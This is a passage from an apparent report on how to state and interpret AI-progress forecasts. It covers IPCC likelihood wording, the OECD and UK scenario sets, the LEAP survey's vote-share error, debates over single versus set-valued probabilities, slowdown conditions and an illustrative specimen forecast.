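A forecast report should say what each range measures, because ranges can measure different things. Murphy and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 22.1% to 23.7% for one LEAP average. That interval shows how precisely they estimated the average answer. It would shrink if they surveyed more people, even if those people disagreed just as much.

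The last format comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. If it can also estimate a probability, it uses words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, "unlikely" means at most 33% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. On this scale, the expert panel's average forecast is "unlikely", the sceptics' is "very unlikely" and the optimists' is "about as likely as not".

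Keeping probability and confidence on separate scales is useful because a forecaster can give a jump a low probability and still have little confidence in that figure. But readers easily confuse "low confidence" with "low probability". Budescu and colleagues also found in 2009 that people interpreted the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

The nearest equivalent in AI forecasting is a table by Sarma and colleagues at RAND. They rate growth in computing power and the general shift towards earlier AGI dates as highly robust signals, and specific dates as poor ones. The ratings are meant to reflect how consistent and independent each signal is. But Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors, so the high rating for the shift in dates is questionable.

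### Scenarios in official reports

Bengio and colleagues write that there is "little expert consensus" on which path AI will take to 2030. They describe four, which they developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and call all of them plausible:

- **Progress stalls.** AI does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably.
- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant that still needs clearly defined tasks.
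- **Progress continues.** AI does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

A path described as "plausible" could have a 5% chance or a 60% chance. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the full OECD study, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) explain that they gave no probabilities for their four scenarios because the uncertainty was too great. They also asked nine specialists what they expected. The answers matched the two middle scenarios, although the specialists considered a wide range of outcomes possible. Someone who read only the scenario descriptions would miss these expectations. Seven of the nine also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, as its chair or as senior advisers, so the two publications are not independent evidence that all four paths are plausible.

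Scenarios without probabilities are hard to prove wrong, but events can rule one out. In the OECD's first scenario, AI levels off at roughly its October 2025 abilities. GPT-5's time horizon was then a little over two hours, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours. Progress could still stall, as Hobbs and colleagues allow, but at a higher level than they described.

Bengio and colleagues give a few probabilities. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. One estimate "increased to 18%" on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues don't specify whose estimate this was, but it was presumably the superforecasters', since the specialists'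 was already 20%. A conditional forecast is much less useful without the matching unconditional one.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios and puts their likelihood outside its scope. Progress slows in two, continues in two and accelerates rapidly in one. The office builds its scenarios for contrast, so reading these counts as odds of 40%, 40% and 20% would be a mistake. For its first set, in 2023, experts voted for the five scenarios they found most diverse and informative.

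Sarma and colleagues make the best case for using forecasts to structure scenarios. They advise planners to prepare for whatever is plausible, serious and hard to handle. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This is good advice for deciding which plans to write, but it doesn't help much with how much to spend on each. A government that can afford only one of two equally expensive precautions needs at least a rough idea of which danger is more likely.

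They also recommend choosing in advance which developments would make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. These triggers need to be more specific. AI will probably complete such projects with a 50% success rate much sooner than with a 99% rate, and there is no agreed way to measure what share of research AI has automated.

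Language models wrote most of the text of the RAND report. The researchers supplied outlines, checked the drafts against the original sources and had the models revise them. They found invented references, outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than in the sources. Overconfident claims matter most in a report about uncertainty, because they can make a tentative forecast look firm even when every number in it is correct. The researchers take responsibility for any remaining errors and don't believe these affect their conclusions.

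### LEAP's 23%

Experts on the LEAP panel predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario for AI progress best matched what had happened. Their average prediction was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in November 2025 as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compares such a share to an election forecast in which Joe Biden gets 55% of the vote. Biden's chance of winning could then be 70% or 90%, but certainly not 55%. The four invented experts below would all answer 23%, although they disagree widely about how likely rapid progress is.

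| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| B | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| C | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| D | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Expert A is certain that progress won't be rapid but expects almost a quarter of the panel to think it was. Expert D considers rapid progress quite likely but expects half the panel not to recognise it. Only C's answer equals the probability C assigns to rapid progress, because C expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

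The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored answers by their squared error, which rewards giving the average of the possible shares, as in the table. If it had used the absolute error, C should have answered 0%, since the most likely outcome is that nobody chooses "rapid". The pseudonymous blogger titotal doubts that many people worked this out, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one participating superforecaster later said he had misread it.

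Bouchard's first objection was that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress, with AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots able to load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected AI to stagnate had no lower option to choose, and such an ambitious minimum might have pulled people's answers upwards. One of the survey's authors replied that "best matching" also covered slower progress, and agreed to add that phrase to the results. The author also noted that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

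Bouchard raised the problem of vote shares on 20 November, and titotal then helped persuade the Forecasting Research Institute to correct its report, which it had done by 2 December. A copy of the institute's announcement on the website LessWrong still has the old wording.

The institute asked such an indirect question so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute also pointed out that its main findings rested on plenty of other evidence, and titotal accepted this point. He suggested asking each expert three things: how likely each scenario is, which one the panel will most often choose, and how many panellists will choose it if the expert is right. The first answer would show what the expert believes, and the institute could score the other two.

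The correction made the sentence accurate but couldn't recover the missing probabilities. Some panellists probably predicted the result of a vote while others gave the chance of rapid progress, and nobody can now tell which answers are which. The 23% therefore shouldn't be used as a probability of rapid progress or included in a pooled forecast.

### One probability, several or none

Some forecasters want a precise probability for every question. Others argue that when people know very little, they should give a set of probabilities or none at all.

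The main argument for precision is that decisions require it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would save $50 million if a jump comes. It is worth buying if the probability of a jump is above 20%, so anyone who decides whether to buy it is acting as if the probability were above or below 20%. Writing that probability down lets other people challenge it.

In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga added a more technical argument against using a set of probabilities. Suppose someone's probabilities for a jump run from 10% to 80%, and they may turn down any bet that looks bad at some point in that range. One bet pays $15 if there is no jump and loses $10 if there is, so it looks bad at 80%. A second pays $15 if there is a jump and loses $10 if there isn't, so it looks bad at 10%. This person may refuse both, even though together they guarantee a profit of $5. Someone with a single probability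 would always want at least one, since the first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%. Defenders of sets reply that a person who knows both bets are coming should judge them as a package, which makes $5 at every probability in the set.

The argument for reporting a set of probabilities is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone with no other information would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin known to be fair and to a coin with an unknown bias. Supporters of a single probability answer that new evidence would change the two estimates differently. After ten heads in a row, the estimate for the fair coin is still 50%, while Laplace's rule puts the other at 11/12, or about 92%. A forecaster could therefore report one probability and say how easily new evidence would change it.

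This works for coins because most people accept the same starting assumption. There is no such agreement for AI. Laplace's rule gave 12% or 40% depending on the starting date, and reporting only the average, 26%, would hide that difference.

But sets have a practical drawback. If a forecaster's probabilities run from 5% to 60% and new evidence triples the odds, they will run from 14% to 82%. The 20% threshold for the $10 million precaution is inside both ranges, so the forecaster still can't say whether to buy it, even after learning something important. A supporter of sets would say this is correct, because the decision depends on which view of AI is right, and would look for a precaution that makes sense on either view. One that cost $2 million and saved the same $50 million would be worth buying at any probability above 4%.

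The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it says nobody can resolve by collecting data or calculating probabilities. A probability can be useful without removing uncertainty, although it can also make planners overconfident and lead them to neglect possibilities that nobody thought to include. People who never give probabilities can't find out whether they are well calibrated. The office does express likelihood in words, since it expects that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030.

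A report can combine the two approaches. Each forecaster should give a precise probability, because only that can be scored, though nobody should base a decision on the difference between 24% and 26%. The report should then show planners how far the forecasters' probabilities differ. If a pooled figure is useful, the report should include the weights, so that readers who trust one camp more can recalculate it.

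### Assumptions about a deliberate slowdown

A forecast of what developers could achieve can differ greatly from a forecast of what they will achieve. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately slows development. The Government Office for Science leaves any intervention by the UK government out of its scenarios so that departments can use them to test their policies. Sarma and colleagues assume more broadly that investment and improvement will continue on roughly their current course.

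Suppose a forecaster gives a jump by 2036 a 40% chance without a deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. The overall probability is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

If one person reports the 40% and another reports the 31%, they will seem to disagree about AI even though they may agree about everything. The gap between the two figures would be wider if they thought a slowdown was more likely.

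The condition also has to be specific. Otherwise, if the jump never comes, the forecaster could point to any new regulation or delayed release as the slowdown that excuses the forecast. Shortages of chips, power or money should not count, because the forecast is partly about how far they will hold AI back.

A forecaster who writes "assuming no slowdown" should say whether this means that nobody is able to slow progress or that nobody happens to, because the two can give different probabilities. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that governments or companies would step in 40% of the time if progress were fast but only 10% of the time if it were slow. If nobody were able to step in, the chance of fast progress would be 50%. Among the cases in which nobody happens to step in, it is 40% (0.30 out of 0.75), because they are less likely to step in when progress is slow.

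Forecasts can also influence whether the condition holds. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies adopted it as a target, which helped keep it true. An alarming AI forecast could instead lead a government to intervene, and the jump might then not happen even though the forecaster was right about the technology.

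### A specimen forecast

The forecast below is an illustration. All its probabilities are invented, and the two camps have equal weight.

| Part | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Event | The best ECI score from any developer rises by at least 42 points within 12 months |
| Deadline | 31 December 2036, with a second forecast for 31 December 2031 |
| How to settle it | Epoch AI's published scores, on the scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |
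| Condition | No deliberate slowdown, meaning no law, treaty or joint commitment that stops at least two of the three leading developers from training more capable models for 12 months or more in total |
| Optimists, if the condition holds | 45% by 2031, 60% by 2036 |
| Sceptics, if the condition holds | 4% by 2031, 10% by 2036 |
| Average, if the condition holds | 24.5% by 2031, 35% by 2036 |
| Chance of a deliberate slowdown by 2036 | 30%, according to both camps |
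| Chance of a jump by 2036 if there is a slowdown | Optimists 20%, sceptics 4%, average 12% |
| Overall chance of a jump by 2036 | 28% |

A gain of 42 points in one year would equal three years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, putting AI two years ahead of the trend. A level jump or a large change in slope could meet this definition, but a threshold crossing needs its own forecast. The definition also has the ECI's weaknesses, so a surge confined to programming and mathematics might meet it.

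Forecasters should also name an observation that would change the forecast and say by how much. Suppose that by the end of 2028 researchers let AI agents choose their own questions and write ten papers without human help, and a leading AI conference accepts at least three after blind review. The optimists give this a 50% chance and the sceptics 10%. If it happens, the optimists' weight rises from 50% to 83%, and the average for 2036, assuming no slowdown, rises from 35% to 52%. If it doesn't, their weight falls to 36% and the average to 28%. These figures cover only the change in weights, and each camp would probably revise its own probability as well.

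Other observations would be reasons to review the forecast, though their effect can't be calculated as exactly. A time horizon that went back to doubling every seven months would count against a jump, as would data showing that extra experiment compute caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. Faster progress on judgement tasks, or a speed-up across all the leading developers, would count in favour. A reader who gives the sceptics three-quarters of the weight can already lower the 2036 average from 35% to 22.5%.
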